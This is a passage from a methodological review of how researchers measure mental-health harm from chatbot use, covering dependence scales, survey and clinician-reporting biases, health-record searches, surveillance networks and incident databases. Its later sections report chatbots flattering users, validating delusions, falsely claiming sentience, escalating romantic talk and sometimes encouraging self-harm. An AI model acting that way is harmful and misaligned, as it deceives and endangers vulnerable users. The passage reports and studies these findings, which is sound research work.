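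Few surveys ask directly about good and bad experiences. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* describes one by Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group. A third of teenagers who had used AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something said or done during the interaction, and about two in five had practised skills with the chatbot and then used them in real life. An uncomfortable moment is at most potential harm, and none of these surveys yields a prevalence of subclinical harm.

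### How answers become "dependence"

Scales of chatbot dependence come closest to measuring subclinical harm. Researchers write statements, ask users how strongly they agree, add up the answers and may call people above some score dependent. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical scale, built for Chinese college students. Its 20 items, based on interviews and theories of problematic internet use, cover loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, changes in mood and negative impacts.

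One common survey statement is "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". Anyone who strongly agrees with it would meet part of the definition of emotional dependence. Another is "I rely too much on AI chatbots", which could equally describe a student who regrets using them to write essays. Adding the responses into a single score therefore combines two different problems.

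Researchers usually check a scale's internal consistency, which is high when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* tested the Spanish version of another scale on 200 students in Paraguay and found high internal consistency. This suggests that the items measure the same thing, but it cannot show at what score a person's life begins to suffer.

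The PHQ-9 has a meaningful cut-off because its items are the diagnostic criteria for depression and clinicians use the score to decide on referrals. Scales of chatbot dependence have no comparable basis for a cut-off, and a high score does not necessarily indicate harm. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* warns against treating reliance on AI as uniformly harmful, since supportive messages from a chatbot can make people feel understood, and some users of social chatbots have become less lonely or less socially anxious.

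The prevalence a survey reports depends on its cut-off score. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students in which 45.8% used chatbots and 8.3% reported heavy dependence, defined as a score of 8 to 10. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a cut-off of 7 would have classed about 16% as heavily dependent, and a cut-off of 9 about 4%.

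The denominator matters as much here, but the summary does not give it. If 8.3% refers to all the students, about 83 were heavily dependent, or 18% of the 460 who used chatbots. If it refers only to the users, about 38 were, or 3.8% of all the students. The summary also lists delusions and paranoia among the students' symptoms, although the findings it reports cover only depression, resilience and dependence. This is probably a copying error, because the next entry, on a different paper about adolescents, has very similar wording. Anyone citing the survey should check the original.

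Even a well-chosen cut-off may not match how users see themselves. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four (26%) somewhat or strongly agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots. All respondents also answered items from existing dependence scales, and this group's overall score was on the "disagree" side of every scale. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest possible, the same as everyone else's.

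Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales fail to capture dependence as young adults experience it. Participants described dependence as using chatbots constantly, saving effort and handing over their learning and decisions. Some said their skills were fading. A programmer had gone from writing code to reviewing it, and a student had relied on AI completely to pass a maths class. Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for anything like companionship.

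Most of this group may therefore not have been emotionally dependent, as their scale scores suggested, but the participants may still have been right that something else was going wrong. A questionnaire should measure emotional dependence separately from other problems. Medians can also hide a minority with serious problems. If 20 of the 74 were distressed without a chatbot, the median would hardly show it. The 26% does not estimate the rate among young adults in general, because the team recruited weekly users through an online research platform and a newsletter for interns.

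### Who takes part, and what they report

Perlis and colleagues used an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer to take online surveys. They set quotas for each state and weighted the answers to match the census on characteristics such as age, education and race. Weighting cannot correct for traits that the census does not record, such as loneliness or time spent online. The panel's members do not seem unusually likely to use AI. About 46% had used it by spring 2025, which is plausible given Pew's figures of 33% in 2024 and 49% in 2026. But more than a quarter of the sample scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which is high for a general population, so the panel may attract people in poorer mental health.

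Smaller studies depend even more on who signs up. Buck and Maheux accepted everyone aged 18 to 25 who responded to their listing on the Prolific platform, which Milton and colleagues also used, and they acknowledge that these respondents may use more online tools than their peers. School surveys reach pupils who would never join a panel, but they miss those who have stopped attending, who may include some of the worst affected.

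Non-response can bias an estimate in either direction. Suppose 5% of regular users have withdrawn from their friends because of a chatbot. If they are half as likely as other users to answer a survey, the estimate will be 2.6%. If the topic interests them so much that they are twice as likely to answer, it will be 9.5%. Perlis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot calculate a response rate for an opt-in panel, since anyone can join. But they invited people to a general opinion survey, so at least the subject of AI should not have influenced who took part.

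Surveys also rely on memory, and few people can accurately recall how often they talked to a chatbot several months ago. Questions about the past year or a whole lifetime can also group people who tried a chatbot once with people who use one every night. Questions about the past two weeks, like those in the PHQ-9, are easier to answer, but they cannot show whether a low mood has lasted for months.

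Embarrassment probably lowers some figures. In Buck and Maheux's anonymous survey, 3.8% of users said they regarded an AI as a romantic partner. Teenagers answering at school or beside a parent may be less willing to admit it. Asking about "you or someone you know" spares people this embarrassment, but the answers no longer measure prevalence.

A survey that asks people whether a chatbot has harmed them requires each respondent to judge what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who loves a companion chatbot has a motive to excuse it, and someone who has recently quit may blame it for too much. In the earlier example of 1,000 regular users, 200 grow lonelier over a year, 50 of them because of the chatbot. If 20 of those 50 do not blame the chatbot, and 50 of the other 150 wrongly do, the survey would show that chatbots made 8% of users lonelier, when the true figure is 5%. Most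 of the people in that 8% would be mistaken about the cause.

Comparing users with non-users avoids this problem but introduces another, because distressed people seek out chatbots. In Hadar Shoval's survey, 47.0% of severely distressed users sought support from AI, compared with 29.3% of all users. Suppose 15% of users were severely distressed for reasons unrelated to chatbots. About 26% of the other users would then have sought support. Severe distress would affect 24% of those who sought support and 11% of those who did not, an odds ratio of about 2.5, even if chatbots had harmed nobody.

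That is far larger than the 1.29 that Perlis and colleagues found. The two are not directly comparable, since most daily AI users do not use it mainly for comfort, but a much weaker version of the same effect would be enough to produce 1.29. Adjusting for age and income would not remove it. But the effect does not apply to everyone in distress. In the same survey, people who tend to avoid closeness were less likely to turn to AI for support, even after accounting for their level of distress.

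Most people report little AI use and few symptoms, so careless respondents who tick boxes at random tend to report more of both, which creates a correlation where none exists. Buck and Maheux removed 44 people who failed at least one of two attention checks. Such checks are a sensible minimum, especially for statements that only a few percent of people agree with.

### Questions that would measure harm

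A better questionnaire would ask separately about each part of the definition of subclinical harm. The example questions below could all fit into a few minutes of a general health survey.

| Subject | Example question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | On how many days in the past four weeks did you use any chatbot for company, comfort or personal advice? | Covers assistant and companion chatbots alike, and separates habits from experiments |
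| Functioning | On how many of those days did you lose sleep, miss work or class, or cancel plans because of it? | Counts events in the person's life instead of agreement with a label |
| Unavailability | The last time you could not use it, how did you feel, and for how long? | Distinguishes distress from inconvenience |
| Duration | When did this start, and is it still happening? | Excludes a bad week |
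| Life before use | In the three months before you began, how often did you see friends? How often do you see them now? | Estimates change without asking for a cause |
| Other causes | Did you move, lose a job, end a relationship or become ill around that time? | Identifies changes that the chatbot may not explain |
| Benefits | On how many days did it help you sleep, work or get in touch with someone? | Gives improvement the same chance to appear as harm |

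Questions about mood and loneliness should come before any mention of chatbots, so that respondents do not adjust their answers to fit a theory about AI. People who never use chatbots should answer the same questions about friends and sleep for comparison, since many people's social lives shrink over a year for ordinary reasons. A question about existing diagnoses would keep serious illness from counting as mild harm.

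Leaving out the question about benefits would bias the whole questionnaire, because a person who is asked only about lost sleep can report nothing else. The Common Sense survey rightly recorded both uncomfortable moments and skills that teenagers had used in real life, though neither question covered lasting change. Researchers should report the share of people who became better off and the share who became worse off, not only the net effect.

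Dependence scales could still be useful if researchers based their cut-offs on a separate assessment of impairment. Clinicians could interview a few hundred respondents with high, middling and low scores, without knowing the scores, and judge whether chatbot use was impairing each person's life. Researchers could then report how often people with a given score were impaired and use those rates to choose a cut-off. They would need to do this separately for companion and assistant chatbots, and for emotional and practical reliance, because the same score may mean different things in each case.

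Questions about life before chatbot use will remain the weakest part of any single survey, because people who feel low today may misremember how they felt a year ago. Surveying the same people again lets researchers compare how they said they felt at each point. Researchers running a one-off survey could still ask people when they started using chatbots and check whether those who began last month already resemble long-term users. If they do, much of the difference between users and non-users probably existed before the users started.

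## What can clinicians and health records show?

Clinicians can supply some information that a single questionnaire lacks. A therapist who sees the same person every week may notice that they are sleeping less or dropping friends, and can judge whether the person has a diagnosable illness. But clinicians meet only people who seek care, and they may never learn about a patient's chatbot use unless they ask. Researchers have surveyed clinicians and searched their notes. A third method is a standing network of clinicians who report every new case they see. Such networks are well established for some rare conditions, but none seems to exist yet for chatbot harm.

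### What psychologists have noticed

In April 2026 the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for US psychologists, surveyed a random sample of licensed practitioners. *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,242 of the 19,727 eligible psychologists invited completed the survey. Among respondents, 77% had patients who had talked to them about using AI for mental health.

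The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* gives figures on effects only for psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots. In this group, 68% had noticed patients who felt supported or validated by a chatbot, and 41% had patients who used one to reinforce healthy coping skills. However, 36% saw patients developing "a level of dependency", and 15% saw patients developing distorted thinking or delusions. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) describes the same group, as does Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* for the figure on dependence. Dolan's article instead gives the 15% as a share of "the respondents". If the narrower group made up half the sample, 36% of it would be only 18% of all the psychologists.

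These categories are broad. Like the dependence scales, "a level of dependency" could cover both emotional and practical reliance. Therapists also use "distorted thinking" for ordinary errors, such as always assuming the worst, while delusions are a symptom of psychosis, so the 15% mixes subclinical and severe problems. The survey's highest percentages measure opinions about risk. For example, 97% said chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, but a psychologist could believe this without having seen a case.

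Only 6.3% of the eligible psychologists completed the survey. If psychologists who had seen a worrying case were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, a true share of 22% would appear as 36% in the results.

### From a share of clinicians to a share of patients

It is tempting to read the 36% as meaning that about a third of patients become dependent. But each psychologist sees many patients, and a single case is enough for a yes. The arithmetic is the same as for the high schoolers and their friends: with n patients each, the share of psychologists who notice a case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the rate among patients. With 60 patients each, 36% of psychologists would notice a case if only 0.74% of patients had the problem. The implied rate depends heavily on the number of patients:

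| Noticed in at least one patient | Share of psychologists | Implied patient rate, 20 patients each | 60 patients each | 150 patients each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt supported or validated | 68% | 5.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Dependence | 36% | 2.2% | 0.74% | 0.3% |
| Distorted thinking or delusions | 15% | 0.8% | 0.27% | 0.1% |

The ratio of benefit to harm also depends on whether psychologists or patients are counted. Psychologists who had seen patients feel supported outnumbered those who had seen distorted thinking or delusions by 4.5 to one. The implied ratio among patients is higher, at about seven to one, because the first ratio counts a psychologist with ten supported patients only once.

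The calculation assumes that cases are spread evenly and that psychologists notice all of them. If cases cluster, the true rate is higher. Suppose half of the psychologists work with people who hardly use chatbots and see no cases. The 36% would then be 72% of the other half, and the average rate across all patients would be 1.05%. Unnoticed cases would raise it further. The table is useful mainly for showing how much a share of clinicians can differ from a share of patients.

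Trends are also hard to read from such figures. In a survey of 300 European therapists by the therapy platform It's Complicated, the share with at least one client who had talked about using AI for mental health rose from 65% to 72% in a year (Balick, 2026, *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI*). If each therapist had 60 clients, the share of clients would have risen from about 1.7% to 2.1%, which is proportionally about twice the increase among therapists. Once nearly every therapist has had one such client, the share of therapists can barely rise, even if many more clients talk about using AI.

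Other surveys of clinicians have asked vaguer questions. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) covers a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. The headline refers to a reported 12-month rise in the number of patients using AI for support, but few practitioners could have calculated such a percentage without having recorded their patients' AI use a year earlier. In the same poll, 80% were concerned that clients were becoming too reliant on AI, and 76% said it was harming clients' wellbeing. These answers are more like responses to Pew's question about what chatbots do to other people than a count of cases.

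The Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated any cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* gives the answer as 31 of 93 respondents, or one in three. But it describes the 31 as having encountered, directly or through a close colleague, someone who used AI for mental health. Such use is much more common than influence on symptoms, and the influence can be good. Counting colleagues' cases can also inflate the figure. If each respondent also knew about the cases of five colleagues, one in three would say yes even if only 6.5% of clinicians had ever had a case.

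BACP's *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI* comes closer to counting events. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy surveyed 2,980 therapists in September 2025. Of these, 28% said clients had reported unhelpful guidance from AI, and 19% said children had received harmful mental health advice. Bad advice is only potential harm, since a child may ignore it.

### The Danish records

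Searching health records avoids the problem of who chooses to answer a survey. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard did this in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, using records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. The records covered all 53,974 patients who had contact with these services between September 2022 and June 2025, and contained 10.7 million clinical notes from that period.

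The team searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, which ChatGPT had suggested. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers independently judged from these notes whether chatbot use might have contributed to each patient's symptoms, and resolved disagreements through discussion. They identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use. Delusions were the most common, with 11 patients, followed by suicidality or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. Every other category, including mania, obsessions, depression and anxiety, had fewer than five.

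The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. At least 36 of the 126 patients therefore fitted none of these descriptions.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone treated and 30% of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot, but neither figure is a prevalence. The 0.07% counts every patient without a relevant note as unharmed, although nobody had systematically asked patients about chatbots. Only 0.23% of patients had a note that mentioned one. If just a tenth of these mostly young patients had used a chatbot, the notes didn't mention it for about 98% of the users. The 30% is probably too high, because clinicians are more likely to record chatbot use that seems worrying than routine use.

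The search terms were also narrow. They would have missed notes that mentioned only "AI", Replika or Character.AI, so the study provides little evidence about companion chatbots. But the criterion for harm was broad. It included cases in which a chatbot was merely the object of a delusion, and a patient with a long-standing fear of surveillance might begin to fear ChatGPT instead of the television without becoming more ill. It also included questions to a chatbot about suicide methods, which a patient might otherwise have typed into a search engine.

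Olsen and colleagues state that the notes do not prove causation or give an incidence rate. The study does show that psychiatric staff have recorded apparent harm in ordinary practice. Earlier evidence had come almost entirely from the news and online forums. But all 38 people were already in psychiatric care, so the study can show very little about harm that falls short of a diagnosis.

### When clinicians ask

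The numbers can look different when clinicians ask patients about technology, as they did in a small audit at a clinic in Ibadan, Nigeria. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* (Lindo, 2026) reviewed patients who came to the clinic with anxiety, depression or stress between April and August 2025. Two clinicians added questions about technology to their routine interviews. Of the 28 patients who completed the screening, 12 named a source of stress specific to AI, and seven of these described distressing interactions with chatbots. Three said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject them or dismiss their feelings.

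Lindo reports the three patients as 25% of the 12 with AI-related stress. They are 10.7% of everyone screened (95% confidence interval about 4% to 27%). The seven patients with chatbot distress are 25% of everyone screened, more than 300 times the share of Danish patients with a potentially harmful note.

Much of this gap probably arises because the Nigerian clinic asked patients directly while the Danish study searched existing notes, but the two groups also differ. The Danish study included every patient in a large psychiatric service, while the Nigerian clinic screened only people with anxiety, depression or stress and excluded those with acute psychosis. The clinic took its questions from a scale of anxiety about AI, which encouraged patients to report problems. Patients also judged for themselves what had made them worse, and depression can make a neutral reply feel like a rejection.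 The paper's count of exclusions is also inconsistent, since removing seven of 38 eligible patients would leave 31, not 28. The 10.7% figure is not a reliable estimate for other clinics, but the audit suggests that a few minutes of questions can uncover experiences that a search of existing notes would miss.

The American psychologists' answers also suggest that much chatbot use goes unnoticed. If their patients turned to AI for their mental health as often as the adults in KFF's poll (16%), a psychologist with only 20 patients would have a 97% chance of treating at least one such person. Yet 23% of the psychologists said no patient had talked to them about it, and many of this group were probably treating users without knowing it.

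Patients often don't disclose their chatbot use. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 63.3% of the 12- to 21-year-olds who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. Since 91.7% of them rated the advice as at least somewhat helpful, most may have seen no reason to mention it. As Abesadze and colleagues point out, clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbot use, so they may miss chatbot-related problems in patients they see regularly.

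Even if clinicians questioned patients perfectly, they would learn only about people in care, who differ from other users. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for mental health advice. People in care may also be more vulnerable to a bad conversation, so applying a clinic's rate of harm to all users would probably exaggerate it. The bias is extreme in specialised practices. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises interviews by The New York Times with more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. One of them, a forensic psychiatrist, cited two cases among about 30 people she had evaluated in a year. Forensic psychiatrists assess people involved in legal proceedings, so that 7% rate is a poor guide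 to the rate among patients in general, let alone all users.

Chatbots may also keep some of the people they harm out of clinics, because people who confide in a chatbot instead of making an appointment will not be in any clinician's caseload until their problems get worse. In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) analysed written comments from 354 of the 766 mental health professionals who answered a survey across 30 countries. Several blamed reliance on AI for delays in seeking help, and one partly attributed a hospital admission to it. The team recruited through professional networks and comments were optional, so the comments cannot show how common such cases are.

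### Why milder harm goes unrecorded

Counts based on health records can miss cases. Under-ascertainment occurs when the people affected never come to the attention of a service. Under-reporting occurs when a service sees a case but does not record it or pass it on. Both are much more common for mild harm than for severe harm.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how risk develops over the course of chatbot use, lists some of the less obvious harms: compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot. Few people would see a doctor about any of these after a month or two. Those who did might mention only the poor sleep, and because that has dozens of common causes, the doctor would record insomnia.

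Suppose 10% of people with subclinical harm see a clinician, the chatbot comes up in a quarter of those cases, and the clinician writes it down in half of them. Of every 1,000 people affected, about 12 would appear in the records. If 80% of people with severe harm saw a clinician, the chatbot came up in half of those cases, and the clinician wrote it down in 90% of them, 360 of every 1,000 would appear. Severe cases would be almost 30 times as likely to be recorded, so they could make up most of the records even if subclinical cases were ten times as common. Researchers sometimes multiply the number of recorded cases to allow for those missed, but a multiplier derived from severe cases would be far too small for subclinical ones.

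Better notes would help with the last of these losses. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* proposes that clinicians ask how and why a patient uses AI, how attached they are to it, and whether it has affected their beliefs, safety or daily functioning. According to the paper, a note saying only "uses ChatGPT" has little clinical value. Its model note records one to two hours of daily use for emotional support, no preference for the chatbot over people, no change in important beliefs, better coping with anxiety and no loss of functioning. With thousands of such notes, researchers could count people who had improved as well as those who had got worse, and could see mild changes that a brief mention would leave out.

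### How awareness raises the count

Harm would also appear to increase if clinicians asked better questions and kept better notes. The Danish team found that notes containing its search terms became more frequent over the study period. Aarhus University's announcement of the study, *New research*, describes this as a clear increase in entries about potentially harmful use, although the search terms also matched notes about harmless use. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He also believes that the 38 cases are a small fraction of the total. Many cases probably are missing, but the increase in notes cannot be used to estimate how many.

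Suppose that chatbots harm 400 of a service's 40,000 patients every year. If clinicians ask one patient in 20 about chatbots in the first year and one in four in the second, and patients answer accurately, the records will contain 20 cases for the first year and 100 for the second. This fivefold increase would be due entirely to clinicians asking more patients.

The service could detect this effect by recording how many patients its clinicians asked. In this example, they asked 2,000 and then 10,000, and 1% reported harm both times. In practice, clinicians tend to start with the patients who worry them most. As they ask others, the rate among those asked will fall even if the true rate stays the same, so the service would need to ask everyone or a random sample to measure the trend reliably. A rougher check for existing records is to compare mentions of harmful and constructive use over time.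 If both grow at the same pace, wider use or more frequent recording is a more likely explanation than chatbots becoming more dangerous.

The epocrates summary advises clinicians to ask patients whether they use chatbots for mental health support and to watch for dependence and distorted thinking. This advice is sensible, but it will probably increase the number of recorded cases in 2027 whether or not the true rate rises.

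### What a reporting network would add

Regulators track the side effects of medicines through permanent reporting schemes, such as the Yellow Card scheme run by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Clinicians and patients can report any suspected side effect without proving that the medicine caused it. Analysts then look for problems that are reported unusually often with one product. For example, they would investigate if mania featured in 5% of the reports about one drug but 0.5% of the reports about all others. Such schemes can reveal unexpected harms, but they cannot measure how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

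The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme accepts reports about some chatbots. *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (MHRA, 2025) gives therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions as an example of what manufacturers should report, and MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* notes that the agency has edited the reporting website to make clear that it takes such reports. But the scheme covers digital products regulated as medical devices, and NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies* explains that others count as wellbeing or lifestyle products. Companies do not sell ChatGPT or Character.AI as medical devices, so the chatbots that most people use largely fall outside the scheme. According to MHRA guidance, manufacturers of regulated devices must report serious incidents, while health services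 are encouraged to report but have no legal duty to do so. Subclinical harms such as lost sleep and neglected friendships would rarely qualify as serious incidents.

Case-card systems are better suited to measuring incidence. The Child and Adolescent Psychiatry Surveillance System in the United Kingdom and Ireland, for example, regularly sends consultant psychiatrists a short list of rare conditions. Each psychiatrist reports how many new cases they have seen or ticks a box if they have seen none. Researchers send a detailed questionnaire about each reported case, check the case against a written definition and remove duplicates. They then calculate incidence by dividing the number of confirmed cases by the population the psychiatrists serve.

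The "no cases" box lets researchers distinguish a psychiatrist who saw no cases from one who ignored the card. Suppose 100 psychiatrists serve a million adults, and 70 of them return every card and report 21 confirmed cases in a year. If the other 30 saw cases at the same rate, the true number is about 30, or 3 per 100,000 adults per year. Without the returns that report no cases, researchers would not know whether to correct the count of 21.

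A version for chatbots would need a definition that clinicians could apply consistently, such as new or clearly worse delusions, mania or suicidal thoughts during a period of intensive chatbot use. Deciding how large a role the chatbot must have played is the difficult part. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. A network that counted all such patients would report far more cases than one that required the chatbot to be the main cause. It would be best to record every case, grade the chatbot's likely contribution and publish a count for each grade.

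The network would also need a comparison group. If 30% of adults in an area used chatbots every week, about 30% of people with new psychosis would be weekly users even if chatbots had no effect. Psychiatrists could ask the same questions of the next patient of similar age whose condition had not worsened, and researchers could compare chatbot use in the two groups. Researchers would need a survey of chatbot use in the same catchment area to express the result per user. Private therapists would be hard to include because their clients may live anywhere.

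As of December 2026, no clinician network appears to be collecting chatbot cases in this way. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (2026) calls for a public register where professionals, users and relatives could report harm, as they do for medicines. Some hospital researchers are gathering cases for individual studies. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a project with Stanford University to examine chat logs, but such a project has no defined catchment area and does not receive regular reports from clinicians who have seen no cases.

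Case cards work for conditions that are rare enough for a clinician to remember each new case and distinctive enough to recognise. They would suit psychosis or a suicidal crisis linked to chatbot use much better than loneliness or lost sleep. To track milder harm, a group of general practices, schools and university counselling services could put the same few questions each month to a random sample of the people they see, whether or not anyone had mentioned a chatbot. With fixed questions and a known number of people asked, greater awareness among staff would have little effect on the trend.

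## What do volunteered reports and incident databases add?

People who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them can also report it unprompted. Support groups, journalists and researchers have gathered hundreds of such accounts, many of them far more detailed than a survey answer or a clinical note. But because people choose whether to come forward, these accounts, like reports of drug side effects, cannot show how common a harm is.

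### Accounts from users and relatives

The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected accounts through a form on its website from August 2025 to February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of the 237 submissions, excluding duplicates, empty forms and accounts with too little detail. Of these, 95 were written by the people affected and 90 by relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent, and a third rater settled disagreements. The published percentages count only features marked as present.

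| Feature | Share of the 185 accounts | Initial agreement between raters | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 55.1% | 70.8% | 0.52 |
| Relationship breakdown | 33.0% | 76.8% | 0.57 |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 31.9% | 73.5% | 0.52 |
| Loss of sleep | 15.7% | 93.5% | 0.80 |
| Harm to others | 2.7% | 93.5% | 0.27 |
| Death by suicide | 2.2% | 100% | 1.00 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 1.00 across everything the team rated, and from 0.44 to 0.80 for symptoms, belief themes and chatbot behaviour. Raters agreed equally often about loss of sleep and harm to others, but harm to others was so rare that chance would have produced about 91% agreement. The two raters disagreed about delusions in 29% of the accounts, so the headline figure of 55.1% depends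 a good deal on the third rater.

The 15.7% for loss of sleep is probably too low even for this group. The form for relatives asked directly whether the person had become isolated, and its checklist of harms included isolation but not lost sleep. Isolation appeared in 56.8% of all accounts. Loss of insight was 37.9 percentage points more common in second-hand accounts than in first-hand ones, perhaps because people with delusions often do not recognise them, or because relatives write in about more severe cases.

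Such accounts can reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about. Among the 102 accounts with delusions, the most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious (46.1%), which a questionnaire written before chatbots became common would have missed. Accounts can also point to a possible problem with a particular product. Most of the 86 accounts that gave a month of onset placed it between April and September 2025, and in April OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Morrin and colleagues note that growing use could also explain the cluster. The form opened that August, so recent cases may have been the most likely to be reported.

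They describe their results as preliminary signal detection, not as a prevalence estimate. About 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and it featured in 126 accounts. If one in ten harmful experiences with ChatGPT led to a submission, there were 1,260 such experiences, but if one in 100,000 did, there were 12.6 million. The accounts are equally consistent with both figures, so they can't establish prevalence. They are also a poor sample of subclinical harm, since the raters suspected a first episode of mental illness in 44.9% of them.

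### Chat logs from people who were harmed

People may not remember most of what happened in a long chatbot relationship, but the messages often survive. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, either directly or through their families. The team recruited through an online survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, so some of the same people may appear in both studies. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the team could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

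The team read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming to be sentient. A language model then applied the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. On a test set of 560 messages, it matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566, slightly below the 0.613 among the raters. It did worse on some rare codes. Two researchers read all 133 messages it flagged as violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

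More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

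Unlike questionnaires, logs preserve the order of events, so a researcher can see whether a grandiose idea began with the user or the chatbot, and what the chatbot did when the user had doubts. But researchers cannot tell from these logs which patterns cause harm, because the team had no comparable logs from heavy users who came to no harm. Chatbots may attribute grand significance to those users' ideas just as often. All 19 logs contained delusions because the team excluded those that did not. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after romantic messages, but an absorbed user would probably both write such messages and keep talking.

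### News stories and incident databases

Most people have heard of chatbot harm through the news, which selects cases even more strongly. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 articles about 36 cases, found through Google News. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 reported a death by suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. Only five described harm that was minor or unclear. Just one article relied mainly on police or medical documents, and only four of the 71 mentioned other possible explanations.

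Part of this severity comes from the search terms, such as "suicide", "psychosis" and "hospitalization", which would have missed a story about someone who stopped seeing friends. The percentages also count articles, so a death covered by ten outlets counts ten times. Lawsuits probably matter more, because they give journalists named people and documents to quote, and families are far more likely to sue over a death than over prolonged loneliness. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit.

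Incident databases also have these biases because they draw on the news. The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public and groups those about the same event. By October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents of all kinds, from 5,300 reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. Mengesha and colleagues warn that both favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harms.

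Their template for a monitoring question, which specifies the subjects, exposure, event and period, makes these problems easier to see. They used it to search both databases for 2025 incidents in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them, and found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database and 77 in the OECD monitor. After they removed duplicates and general stories from the 77, three individual cases remained. The 12 entries in the AI Incident Database represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm, almost all from two entries about large numbers of users or chatbot characters. The count for the same question and year could therefore be three or 110,025, depending on the database and on what counts as a case.

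### Treating incidents as public health data

Mengesha and colleagues next estimate exposure and harm separately, so that growth in chatbot use does not look like growing danger. They combine OpenAI's company-wide log counts with estimates of American user numbers and of how often its models respond badly:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
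| Those in which the chatbot responded harmfully | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | About 0.55 times |

Harmful responses increased, but the risk per conversation fell by nearly half. This pattern, termed "mitigating", has a 58.6% probability after allowing for uncertainty in the inputs. The probability that risk per conversation and exposure both rose is 9.8%. In the remaining cases, the trend is unclear.

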